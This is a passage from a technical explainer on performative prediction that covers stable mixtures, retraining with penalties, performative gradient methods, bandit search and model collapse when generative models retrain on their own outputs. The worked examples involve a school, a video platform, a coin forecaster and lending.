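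E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + τ for every θ′, with θ drawn from μ and then z from D(θ).

As with a single stable model, the data are the same on both sides.

The school could look for stability by mixing the two models that retraining alternates between, 0 and 1, in equal shares. But pupils with a forecast of 0 graduate and pupils with a forecast of 1 drop out, so every forecast is as wrong as possible and the average loss is 1. A constant forecast of 1/2 has a loss of only 0.25 on the same data, so the mixture is far from stable.

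If we instead mix 0.49 and 0.51 equally, pupils with a forecast of 0.49 get help and graduate, and pupils with a forecast of 0.51 drop out. The loss is 0.51² = 0.2601 in both cases. Half of all pupils graduate, so the best constant forecast is again 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.0101. For models at a distance a on either side of 1/2, the gap is a + a², which we can make as small as we like by reducing a.

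The gap never reaches zero, though. Every model has a loss of at least 1/4 on its own data, and only θ = 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1/4. The best constant forecast never has a loss above 1/4, so a mixture with no gap would have to use θ = 1/2 every time. In that case, every pupil gets help and graduates, so a forecast of 1 would have had zero loss.

### From low regret to stability

To find stable mixtures without knowing the distribution map, Farina and Perdomo use online learning, a branch of machine learning that makes no assumptions about where the data come from. In each round t, the learner picks a model θₜ and an adversary then picks a loss function ℓₜ, possibly after seeing θₜ. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

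Regret(T) = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min Σ ℓₜ(θ),

where the sums run over the T rounds and the minimum is over θ. An algorithm has *no regret* if Regret(T)/T is guaranteed to go to zero, whatever the adversary does. Such algorithms have existed for decades. Gradient descent with shrinking steps is one of them, if the losses are convex and the parameter set is bounded.

A population that reacts to the deployed model is a special case of this adversary. It sees θₜ and responds with a data point zₜ from D(θₜ), which gives the loss ℓₜ(θ) = ℓ(zₜ; θ). If a deterministic no-regret algorithm produces θ₁, …, θ_T in this way and the loss is bounded, then the mixture that weights these models equally is Regret(T)/T-stable, on average over the random data. The theorem holds for any distribution map, including those with jumps.

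The proof is short. For any rival θ′, the mixture's expected disadvantage is

(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

If we replace each expectation with its value at the observed zₜ, the sum is at most Regret(T)/T by the no-regret guarantee. The two sums differ only by sampling noise. Since the algorithm chooses θₜ before it sees zₜ, this noise averages zero in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Its running total is a *martingale*, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and has an expected value of zero. The mixture's expected disadvantage is therefore also at most Regret(T)/T. The proof doesn't require comparing D(θ) with D(θ′), so the bound holds however far apart they are. For a single run, rather than the average over runs, the bound has an extra term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

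One algorithm covered by the theorem is very close to ordinary retraining. Instead of refitting to the latest data only, the developer refits to all the data collected so far, a method known as *follow the leader*. If the school starts at 0 and takes one observation per round, its forecasts are then

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

Each forecast is the share of past pupils who graduated. When that share is exactly 1/2, the next pupil gets help and graduates. This raises the share slightly above 1/2, so the pupil after that gets no help. The uniform mixture over the first 10 forecasts has a stability gap of 0.19, mostly because of the first two forecasts. By 1,000 rounds, the gap is 0.003. For strongly convex losses, the gap after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/T. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent gives a rate of 1/√T.

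The same argument works when several developers share an environment, such as navigation apps whose routes jointly determine the traffic. Earlier results required the square root of the sum of the developers' squared ratios εβ/γ to be below 1. Nine apps with a ratio of 0.4 each would fail this condition. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, the mixture over their joint history is stable whether or not this condition holds. The argument also extends to populations that remember earlier models, but there it guarantees that no single model would have done better over the whole sequence of data.

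### What a stable mixture does not guarantee

A stable mixture generally can't be replaced by its average. In the school example, the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.5, and deploying that model alone leaves a gap of 1/4. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that averaging works when the loss is strongly convex and εβ/γ is at most 1, for mixtures that satisfy a slightly stronger form of stability. Averaging such a mixture therefore gives a single stable model in the cases the older theory covers, and also when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining may not converge.

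Stability also doesn't imply low risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* mentions problems in which stable solutions have the highest possible risk. The coin from the first section becomes such a problem if μ = 0, so that the feature has no effect of its own, ε = 0.6, and θ is limited to between −1/2 and 1/2. The only stable model is then θ = 0, which forecasts 50% every time, and retraining converges to it. But the risk is 1/4 − 0.2θ², so every other model has lower risk. With θ = 1/2, the model predicts heads with certainty when X = 1, the coin then lands heads 80% of the time, and the risk is 0.20 instead of 0.25.

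A model with low risk may still lead to outcomes people don't want. In the school example, the mixture of 0.49 and 0.51 has nearly the lowest risk of any model, but it effectively decides at random which pupils get help, and half of all pupils drop out. Forecasting 0 for every pupil has the highest risk, but every pupil graduates.

The theorem allows any distribution map, but it restricts the loss, because a no-regret algorithm has to exist. Farina and Perdomo show that without convexity there may be no approximately stable mixture. In their example, the data point always equals θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)². Every model has the highest possible loss on its own data, and on the data from any mixture, some single model would have had a loss at least 1/4 lower than the mixture's. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters either, so the guarantee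 doesn't cover the models that most developers now train.

The last limitation is the number of deployments needed. If the gap shrinks as 1/√T after T deployments, reaching a tolerance τ of 0.01 takes about 10,000 of them. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters. At each deployment, their method estimates the average gradient on the data the deployment induces and discards the part of the parameter set where the loss would rise. Once the remaining region is small enough, the method uses the recorded gradients to compute the weights of a stable mixture, with no further deployments.

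With one parameter, this amounts to bisection. The school would deploy 1/2, then 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2 from above. After 10 deployments, an equal mixture of the first and last models has a gap of about 0.0005, compared with 0.19 for follow the leader. For a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constants. With a million parameters, it gives several million, far more than the 10,000 we started with. The method is therefore most useful for small models that must be very close to stable.

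### Signals that the model does not affect

Moritz Hardt's approach to strong feedback, in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, keeps a single model but assumes more about the data. The example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer. After the platform deploys a predictor h, the average watch time of video x, measured relative to some baseline, is

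E[Y | X = x] = αf\*(x) + c·h(x).

The *stable signal* f\* is whatever affects watch time regardless of the model, such as the quality of the video, and α > 0 is its strength. The coefficient c is the strength of the feedback. If c = 3, raising a prediction by one minute raises the actual watch time by three minutes.

The platform retrains with squared loss plus a penalty δf(X)² on large predictions. If a video's average watch time is m, the best prediction a minimises (a − m)² + δa², which gives a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the formula for m,

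fₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + c·fₜ)/(1 + δ).

The platform's choices may also change how often each video appears in the data. This doesn't affect the formula, as long as every video still appears, because the refit treats each one separately. If c ≠ 1 + δ, the only fixed point is

f_δ = αf\*/(1 + δ − c),

and each round multiplies the distance to it by c/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges whenever |c| < 1 + δ. However strong the feedback is, a large enough penalty makes the predictions converge to a positive multiple of the stable signal.

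Suppose α = 0.1, c = 3 and δ = 5. Each round then triples the distance to the fixed point without the penalty and halves it with the penalty. Now suppose a good video has f\* = 1, a bad one has f\* = −1, and the first model ranks the bad one above the good one.

| Round | Good video, δ = 5 | Bad video, δ = 5 | Good video, no penalty | Bad video, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
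| 1 | 0.017 | 0.483 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.096 | 1.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 4.0 | 77.0 |
| 5 | 0.032 | −0.001 | 12.1 | 230.9 |
| Limit | 0.033 | −0.033 | diverges | diverges |

Without the penalty, the initial mistake grows faster than the signal can correct it. Adding the penalty makes the mistake fade, and the good video ranks first from round 5 onwards.

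The penalised model ranks the videos in the right order but predicts the wrong watch times. In the limit, it predicts 0.033 for the good video, whose actual watch time is 0.1 + 3 × 0.033 = 0.2, six times as high. The original loss, without the penalty, has a stable point at αf\*/(1 − c) = −0.05f\*. The model at that point is accurate but ranks the videos in reverse order. It predicts −0.05 for the good video, so the platform hides the video, and its watch time is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, as predicted. If the platform wants to rank videos by quality, it should prefer the penalised model, even though that model isn't stable under the original loss.

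### Normalising instead of penalising

To choose δ, the platform needs some idea of how large c is. If only the ranking matters, it can instead rescale the predictor to length 1 before each deployment, where length means the root mean square of the predictions over a fixed reference set of videos. With f\* also scaled to length 1, each deployed predictor zₜ leads to

zₜ₊₁ = (αf\* + c·zₜ)/‖αf\* + c·zₜ‖.

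Let φₜ be the angle between zₜ and f\*, which is zero when the two predictors are identical. For any c ≥ 0, and any starting point except the exact opposite of f\*,

tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (c/(α + c))ᵗ tan(φ₀/2).

This happens because each round adds the same small push αf\* in the direction of the signal, and rescaling keeps the rest of the predictor from growing so large that the push has little effect. The predictor therefore converges to f\* however strong the positive feedback is, but it may do so slowly. With α = 0.1 and c = 3, each round multiplies the bound by 3/3.1, or about 0.968, so halving the bound takes about 21 rounds, whereas the penalty of δ = 5 halved the distance in one.

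### Measuring the feedback from two refits

The platform may not have to wait for convergence at all. If we subtract the penalised recursion at one round from the same recursion at the next, the stable signal cancels and leaves

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = (c/(1 + δ))(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

The ratio b of two successive changes therefore gives the strength of the feedback, c = (1 + δ)b, and the signal is then αf\* = (1 + δ)(fₜ₊₁ − b·fₜ). For the bad video in the table, the penalised predictions start at 1, 0.483 and 0.225, so the changes are −0.517 and −0.258. Their ratio is 0.5, which gives c = 6 × 0.5 = 3 and αf\* = 6 × (0.483 − 0.5) = −0.1. The method works equally well on the diverging run without a penalty, where the predictions are 1, 2.9 and 8.6. The ratio of the changes is 5.7/1.9 = 3, so c is again 3.

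In theory, two refits are enough to separate what the model caused from what would have happened anyway. The calculation assumes that each refit is exact. With finite data, the ratio becomes unreliable once the changes are no larger than the sampling error, so the early rounds are the most informative. The calculation also assumes that the signal and the feedback stay the same between rounds. If video quality drifts, the predictions change for that reason too, and one run can't show how much of the change is due to feedback.

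### How much depends on linearity

All of these results assume that the best prediction is a linear function of the deployed one, plus a fixed signal. The outcome can still respond nonlinearly if the loss matches the response. For yes-or-no outcomes and the usual logistic loss, for example, the log-odds, rather than the probability, have to respond linearly. A cutoff still violates the assumption. In the school example, a penalty of δ = 5 stops the alternation, and the school settles on a forecast of 1/6. But every pupil then gets help and graduates, so 1/6 reflects only the size of the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful solutions.

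The guarantee about rankings also requires c to be the same for every video. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows that if c varies, retraining still converges under a large enough penalty, but the limit for each video is its signal divided by 1 + δ − c(x). Suppose δ = 5, and a video with a signal of 0.1 has c = 1 while one with a signal of 0.08 has c = 4. The limits are 0.1/5 = 0.02 and 0.08/2 = 0.04, so the video with the weaker signal ranks first because it gains more from promotion. The platform could correct this by estimating c separately for each video from two refits, but it would need enough data on every video to measure how its prediction changes.

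## How can a model be optimised for the data it will cause?

Retraining takes the coin forecaster to θ = 0.25, although θ = 0.333 has a lower performative risk. To reach θ = 0.333, the forecaster has to follow the slope of the performative risk itself, and that slope depends on how the coin would respond to a different forecast.

### The term that retraining leaves out

Suppose D(θ) has a probability density p_θ(z) that varies smoothly with θ. The performative risk is the integral of ℓ(z; θ)p_θ(z) over all data points, so θ appears in both factors, and the product rule gives

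∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p_θ(z) dz.

As in the policy-gradient derivation, we can replace ∇p_θ with p_θ∇log p_θ, which turns both integrals into averages over the induced data:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

We can call E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] the *fit term* and E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)] the *shift term*. The fit term is the ordinary gradient of the loss on current data. The shift term multiplies the loss by the score function of the induced distribution, and measures how the risk changes when the model makes some data points more common and others rarer. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the shift term with a formula known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE.

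Retraining and repeated gradient descent both hold the data fixed, so they use only the fit term and settle where it is zero.

For the coin, the fit term is 2(θ − μ − εθ), which is zero at the stable point. To get the shift term there, take the case X = 1. Heads has a probability of 0.75 and a loss of 0.0625, while tails has a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 0.5625. Raising θ makes heads likelier, so the score is 0.2/0.75 = 0.267 for heads and −0.2/0.25 = −0.8 for tails. The shift term is therefore

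0.75 × 0.0625 × 0.267 − 0.25 × 0.5625 × 0.8 = −0.1.

For other values of θ the same calculation gives −2εθ.

| θ | Fit term | Shift term | Slope of the performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.160 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

Leaving out the shift term makes little difference here, but in other problems it can ruin the result. In a one-product version of a pricing problem from Izzo and colleagues, a shop sets a price p for a product whose average demand is 10 − 2p. The loss is minus the revenue, so the fit term is −(10 − 2p) and the shift term is 2p. Repeated gradient descent uses only the fit term, which treats demand as fixed, so it raises the price until it reaches 5 and sales stop. With both terms, the slope is zero at p = 2.5, where the revenue is 12.5.

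Data from a single deployment generally don't reveal the shift term. At θ = 0.25, the coin lands heads 75% of the time when X = 1. That is equally consistent with μ = 0.25 and no feedback, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and with μ = 0 and ε = 1, although the best θ is different in each case. Because the forecast is a fixed function of X, its effect on the coin can't be separated from the effect of X itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that developers can separate the two effects if they recorded the predictions and had randomised them appropriately. Otherwise they have to deploy different models or make assumptions about the response.

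### How far apart can the stable and optimal models be?

If the feedback is weak, the developer may not need the shift term. Perdomo and colleagues proved that when the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves,

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be this distance. The stable model is the best fit to the data it induces, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least (γ/2)d². Deploying the optimal model instead moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the excess loss. Therefore (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by (γ/2)d gives the bound.

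In the coin example, the losses for heads and tails differ by 2θ. If θ is at most 1/2, then L = 1 and the bound is 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.083.

The bound can become useless when feedback is stronger. In the earlier version of the coin with μ = 0, ε = 0.6 and θ between −1/2 and 1/2, the stable model, θ = 0, has the highest risk of any allowed model. The bound is 0.6, which rules out no model because every allowed model is within 0.5 of the stable one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct similar problems in which the stable model's excess risk is arbitrarily large.

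### When the risk curves the wrong way

The performative risk of this coin is concave (it curves downwards), although the loss on any fixed data curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues showed that this happens when ε is between 1/2 and 1, where retraining still converges.

We can see how this happens by treating DPR(φ, θ) as a surface. The performative risk is its height along the diagonal φ = θ. The curvature along the diagonal is the curvature in θ, plus the curvature in φ, plus twice the mixed derivative, which measures how much the slope in θ changes as the data move. Strong convexity makes the curvature in θ at least γ, but the mixed derivative can be as low as −εβ. If the curvature in φ isn't negative, the total is at least

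γ − 2εβ.

Miller and colleagues proved this bound under a condition they call *mixture dominance*. It requires that, when the average of two models is deployed, any fixed model's loss on the resulting data is no higher than its loss on a mixture of the data that the two models would induce separately. The performative risk is then convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. For the coin, the curvature is exactly 2 − 4ε.

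This threshold can also be too pessimistic, because the direction of the response may matter more than its strength. The shop's loss, 2p² − 10p, is convex, and would be more convex if customers reacted more strongly to the price. If demand rose with the price instead, the loss would be concave, however weak the effect. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for linear classifiers when rejected applicants alter their features in proportion to the model's coefficients. If these changes make the two classes harder to tell apart, the performative risk is convex for any strength of feedback. The result assumes that altering the features doesn't change anyone's true class.

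Convexity lets a developer find the optimum by following the slope downhill. Without it, this method may lead to a model that is better than similar models but not the best overall.

### Estimating the slope from past deployments

*Performative gradient descent*, the method Izzo and colleagues propose, adds an estimate of the shift term to the ordinary gradient. It assumes that the developer knows the family that the data distribution belongs to, such as normal distributions with a certain variance, but not how the distribution's parameters f, such as its mean, depend on the model. By the chain rule, the shift term for a single parameter is

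E[ℓ(z; θ) · (df/dθ) · ∂log p(z; f)/∂f].

The only missing quantity is df/dθ. The developer starts with a few rounds of repeated gradient descent and estimates f after each deployment. Dividing the change in f by the change in θ gives an approximate derivative, and from then on each update uses both terms. For a model with many parameters, the developer needs at least as many past deployments as parameters to estimate all the derivatives.

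The steps between deployments must be large enough for the real changes in f to exceed its errors, but small enough for f to respond roughly linearly. Izzo and colleagues' theorem for one parameter balances these two sources of error and shows that the slope of the risk approaches zero until the error in f dominates. If that error is at most δ, progress stops after about δ^(−4/5) deployments, or about 40 for δ = 0.01, ignoring constants. The theorem assumes that the performative risk is convex.

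In a simulated spam problem, where spammers adapted their emails to the filter, the method reached a loss about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent did. In a simulated regression problem, it cut the loss by more than a factor of ten. Both simulations used normally distributed data, so the method's main assumption was true by design.

Cyffers and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and replace it with a weaker one. They assume that each observed data point z is a fixed point u that the model has moved in a known way. The shift term is then the average of

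(dz/dθ)ᵀ ∇_z ℓ(z; θ),

where ∇_z ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. In the credit simulator from earlier, for example, each alterable feature moves by −εθ, so the shift term is −ε times the average gradient of the loss with respect to those features. The lender needs to know ε but not the distribution of incomes or credit lines.

This version is also less noisy. Cyffers and colleagues compared the two estimators for predicting the mean of normally distributed data with d features. When the model equals the mean of its own data, the score-function estimator has (d² + 6d + 8)/4 times the variance of theirs, or 42 times for ten features. Subtracting the best constant baseline from the loss reduces this factor to 1 + d/2, or 6 for ten features. They also tried learning how the data responds to the model from successive deployments, instead of assuming it. This gave similar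 accuracy in simulations but has no guarantee of convergence.

### Fitting a model of the response

A developer can also estimate the whole distribution map before optimising. Miller and colleagues' *two-stage* method does this for *location families*, in which deploying θ adds a linear function of θ to data that otherwise stay the same. The developer first deploys randomly chosen models and uses the resulting data to estimate the linear function. The second stage is an ordinary optimisation problem, because the estimated map predicts the data for any candidate model. If the response is linear, this takes far fewer samples than searching for the optimum by comparing the risks of neighbouring models. However, the first stage exposes real customers to randomly chosen models.

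Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, extend this approach to maps of any chosen form, including forms that are wrong. They split the resulting model's excess risk into an error from finite data, which shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, and an error from the wrong form, which remains however much data the developer collects.

In the coin example, suppose the forecaster knows that μ = 0.2 but estimates ε as 0.22 when its true value is 0.2. The estimated optimum is 0.2/(1 − 0.44) = 0.357, and its true risk exceeds the minimum by 0.0003. The stable model's risk exceeds the minimum by 0.0042, about twelve times as much, so even a rough estimate of the feedback is useful.

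Suppose instead that the coin's response levels off. When X = 1, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.4θ up to θ = 0.25 and stays at 0.8 beyond that. A forecaster who deploys only θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 sees heads 70% and 80% of the time, fits a straight line, and again calculates an optimum of 0.333. But the true optimum is θ = 0.3, where the risk is 0.1600, compared with 0.1611 at θ = 0.333. Retraining from θ = 0 reaches the true optimum after three refits. The stable model is also optimal here because the coin doesn't respond to small changes in θ around 0.3. Whether a fitted map beats retraining therefore depends on how accurate the map is near the optimum.

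Researchers have recently tried to measure or reduce this risk. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) provides statistical inference for the plug-in optimum and bounds its distance from the true optimum by how far the chosen form is from the real map. The bound requires either the true or the fitted performative risk to be strongly convex, and in practice a developer can check only the fitted one. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a more cautious option in their survey, which is to consider a set of maps around the best estimate and choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk across that set.

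*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a form for how the data respond to the model by modelling people's decisions. In its main example, an employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold, and workers decide whether to train for the job. Suppose the wage is worth 10 units, and 80% of trained workers pass the test but only 30% of untrained ones do. Training is then worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 units to a worker. If 40% of workers train, then 40% must have a training cost below 5. By trying other thresholds, the employer can trace out the whole distribution of costs and predict how many workers would train under any threshold. The method requires a small set of possible actions, and the model must affect the data only through people's choice among them. For instance, the threshold can't change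 the distribution of scores among trained workers.

### Searching with few assumptions

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, neither fit a map nor assume that the risk is convex. They adapt methods for bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Each model is a machine, and deploying it reveals its risk. But a deployment also reveals data, on which the developer can calculate any other model's loss. If the data move by at most ε per unit of θ, the true risk of an untried model θ′ must satisfy

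PR(θ′) ≥ DPR(θ, θ′) − Lε‖θ′ − θ‖,

and a matching upper bound has a plus sign in place of the minus.

Suppose the coin forecaster has deployed only θ = 0.25, which has a risk of 0.1875. A model at distance d from 0.25 then has a risk of at least 0.1875 + d² − 0.2d. This exceeds 0.1875 whenever d is above 0.2, so the forecaster can rule out every θ below 0.05 or above 0.45 without trying it. With an ordinary bandit method, the forecaster would know only the risk at 0.25 and couldn't rule out anything yet.

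The algorithm keeps discarding models in this way and deploys those that remain. After T deployments, the excess risk of its final model is at most on the order of

T^(−1/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

where d now stands for the problem's *zooming dimension*, which measures how many nearly optimal models there are and is at most the number of parameters. The bound shrinks with the feedback, but the number of deployments it requires grows very quickly with the dimension. For d = 10, halving the excess risk takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as many deployments. Bandit search is therefore practical only for models with few parameters, unless most of them are clearly bad. A developer with limited data may do better with a somewhat inaccurate map, whose statistical error shrinks as 1/√n.

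### Should a developer want the optimal model?

Izzo and colleagues argue that training aims at good performance after deployment, so performative risk is the right objective and stability is only a substitute. The shop example supports this view, because at the stable price the shop sells nothing and its customers go without the product. Anticipating a response isn't always manipulative either. For example, a spam filter works better if it accounts for how spammers will adapt.

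The objection is that the shift term rewards steering people, whether or not it is good for them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a result on strategic classification. Under the standard assumption that all applicants respond perfectly rationally, the optimal rule imposes a higher *social burden*, the cost that qualified applicants bear to be accepted, than the optimal rules under a broad class of other assumptions. For instance, a college that expects every applicant to pay for coaching may set a standard that good students can't meet without it.

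A stable model only has to predict the outcomes that follow from its own use, so stability doesn't reward steering those outcomes. This makes the model's forecasts more trustworthy, but the model can still do harm. For example, a lender's model can be stable even when the high rates it sets cause the defaults it predicts.

Much of the disagreement is about what the loss should include. Suppose heads in the coin example means that a borrower defaults, and that high-risk borrowers (X = 1) default with probability 0.6 + 0.2f when the forecast is f. The stable forecast is 75%, and 75% of them default. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83.3%, which raises the default rate to 76.7%. Now suppose the lender adds 1 to the loss for every default, to reflect the harm to the borrower. The stable forecast remains 75%, because the added term depends directly only on the outcome and so doesn't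 change which forecast best fits the data. But the optimal forecast falls to 66.7%, and the default rate falls to 73.3%. Optimising the performative risk is therefore worse for these borrowers than stability if the loss measures only accuracy, and better if it includes the harm. In both cases, the optimal forecast differs from the borrowers' actual risk, which matters if anyone else relies on it.

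The choice can also matter more for developers who have more influence over their users' data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe *performative power* as the furthest a firm could move its users' data, on average, through any action available to it. Under suitable conditions, replacing the model that best fits current data with the optimal model lowers the risk by at most a constant times this power. A small navigation app can hardly change the traffic, so it has little to gain from steering it, but a dominant app may have a great deal to gain. The same choice arises for reinforcement learning policies that change their own environment.

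Strong steering can also make a model harder to evaluate. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) covers developers who train on a sample of people and deploy to a whole population, when both groups may react to the predictions. In the worst case, the sample confirms the predictions and the population contradicts them. The paper gives guarantees on how closely the model's error in the sample will match its error in the population. It illustrates them with German employment records, for a job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The guarantees became weaker as the centre assigned more people to training.

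## What happens when generative models train on their own outputs?

Nobody knows exactly how borrowers will respond to a lender's model. When a generative model trains on its own text or images, however, we can write down the distribution map, because the data are whatever the model produces. Let p_θ(z) be the probability that model θ generates the output z. The usual loss is ℓ(z; θ) = −log p_θ(z), which is low when the model gives the training data a high probability. If a share λ of the training data comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed outside source P\*, such as human writing, then

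D(θ) = (1 − λ)P\* + λp_θ.

The average loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals that of its training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, retraining therefore just reproduces the mixture. If Pₜ is the model's distribution after t rounds,

Pₜ₊₁ − P\* = λ(Pₜ − P\*).

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* derives that, in next-token prediction, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model and human text by λ, the synthetic fraction of the training data. Even if 90% of the data are synthetic, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds.

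The gap still goes to zero if the outside share shrinks over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity over all rounds. If the share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the gap only shrinks toward half its original size.

Convergence is much slower if the developer keeps all past data and adds to them. The current model already matches the existing pool, so adding its outputs leaves the pool's distribution unchanged. Only the fresh outside data change the next model, and each round's fresh data make up a smaller share of the growing pool. If a tenth of each addition is fresh, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

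With λ = 1, retraining never changes the model, so every model is performatively stable. Pure self-training is exactly at the threshold of the contraction theorem. For example, suppose a model θ generates numbers with mean θ and variance 1, and refits its mean with squared loss. Then ε = 1 and β = γ, so εβ/γ = 1, and mixing in outside data lowers the ratio to λ. The performatively optimal model always produces the same thing, because the average loss of a model judged on its own outputs is the entropy of those outputs, which is lowest when they never vary.

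### What sampling noise does

In practice, each new model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's outputs. Suppose a model generates 100 texts per round, and its successor uses each opening phrase at the same rate as in that sample. A phrase that the first model uses 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being missing from the sample, and if it is missing, no later model can produce it.

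Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that a process like this always ends with a single output. Sampling doesn't change the expected share of any phrase, so a phrase's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability. The authors call the general decline *model collapse*. Rare outputs disappear early, and later the model produces little variety.

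Sampling noise alone acts slowly, though. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) proved that if you repeatedly fit a normal distribution to its own samples, its expected standard deviation shrinks at least geometrically, though larger samples slow the decline. In one dimension, it halves about every 275 rounds with 100 samples per round, and about every 28,000 rounds with 10,000.

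Real models can degrade faster because they also make systematic errors, and an error that recurs in the same direction every round adds up much faster than random noise. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish errors that occur because the model cannot represent the true distribution from those that occur because training does not find the best fit.

### The model-collapse experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then continued each 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. When the later models trained on no original data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower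 is better. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random, so this method probably removed some variety by itself.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found faster degradation in images. They trained the image generator StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces, then trained each new model from scratch on 70,000 images generated by its predecessor. Cross-hatched artefacts in the early images became more prominent with each generation, and the damage was noticeable after five. In a similar experiment, generated images of handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

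Developers often avoid unusual outputs by sampling mainly from the most typical ones. When Alemohammad and colleagues did this, individual images stayed realistic, but variety disappeared even faster than without it. Checking the quality of individual outputs can therefore miss this kind of collapse.

### Keeping some real data

In the most damaging of these experiments, the researchers discarded all the real data after the first round. Bertrand and colleagues instead studied what happens when developers keep it. Let r be the ratio of synthetic to real data, so that λ = r/(1 + r). Let ω be the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model available, γ the curvature of the average loss near that model, and L the rate at which the curvature changes with the data. If a model starts close enough to the best one and

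r(1 + Lω/γ) < 1/2,

retraining converges to the best model. Even for a model class that fits the data perfectly (ω = 0), this guarantee requires the synthetic share to be below one third.

Bertrand and colleagues connect their result to performative prediction. They assume the loss is curved only near the best model, whereas Perdomo and colleagues assume strong convexity everywhere. Because the assumption is local, the guarantee of Bertrand and colleagues holds only for models that start near the best one. With finite samples, the model stays close to the best one without reaching it. If each round reduces the previous error to a fraction ρ of its size and adds a new error of size e, the total error is at most about e/(1 − ρ), or ten times e when ρ = 0.9.

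The limit of one third came from the proof. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to any synthetic share below 1, provided the model class fits the real data well enough. With a perfect fit, its convergence rate matches the factor of λ per round in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

Bertrand and colleagues also fine-tuned image generators repeatedly on a fixed set of real images and varying amounts of synthetic ones. Training only on synthetic images degraded every model. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the diffusion model EDM remained stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On a set of 70,000 face images, it was stable when there were fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones.

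Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded, less optimistically, that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline. In their experiment with faces, however, the pool of synthetic images grew every round, so the real share kept falling, and they trained each model from scratch. Either difference could explain the disagreement. They also found that fresh real data in every round can prevent the decline, and that the final quality then doesn't depend on the first model's quality.

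### Accumulating data instead of replacing them

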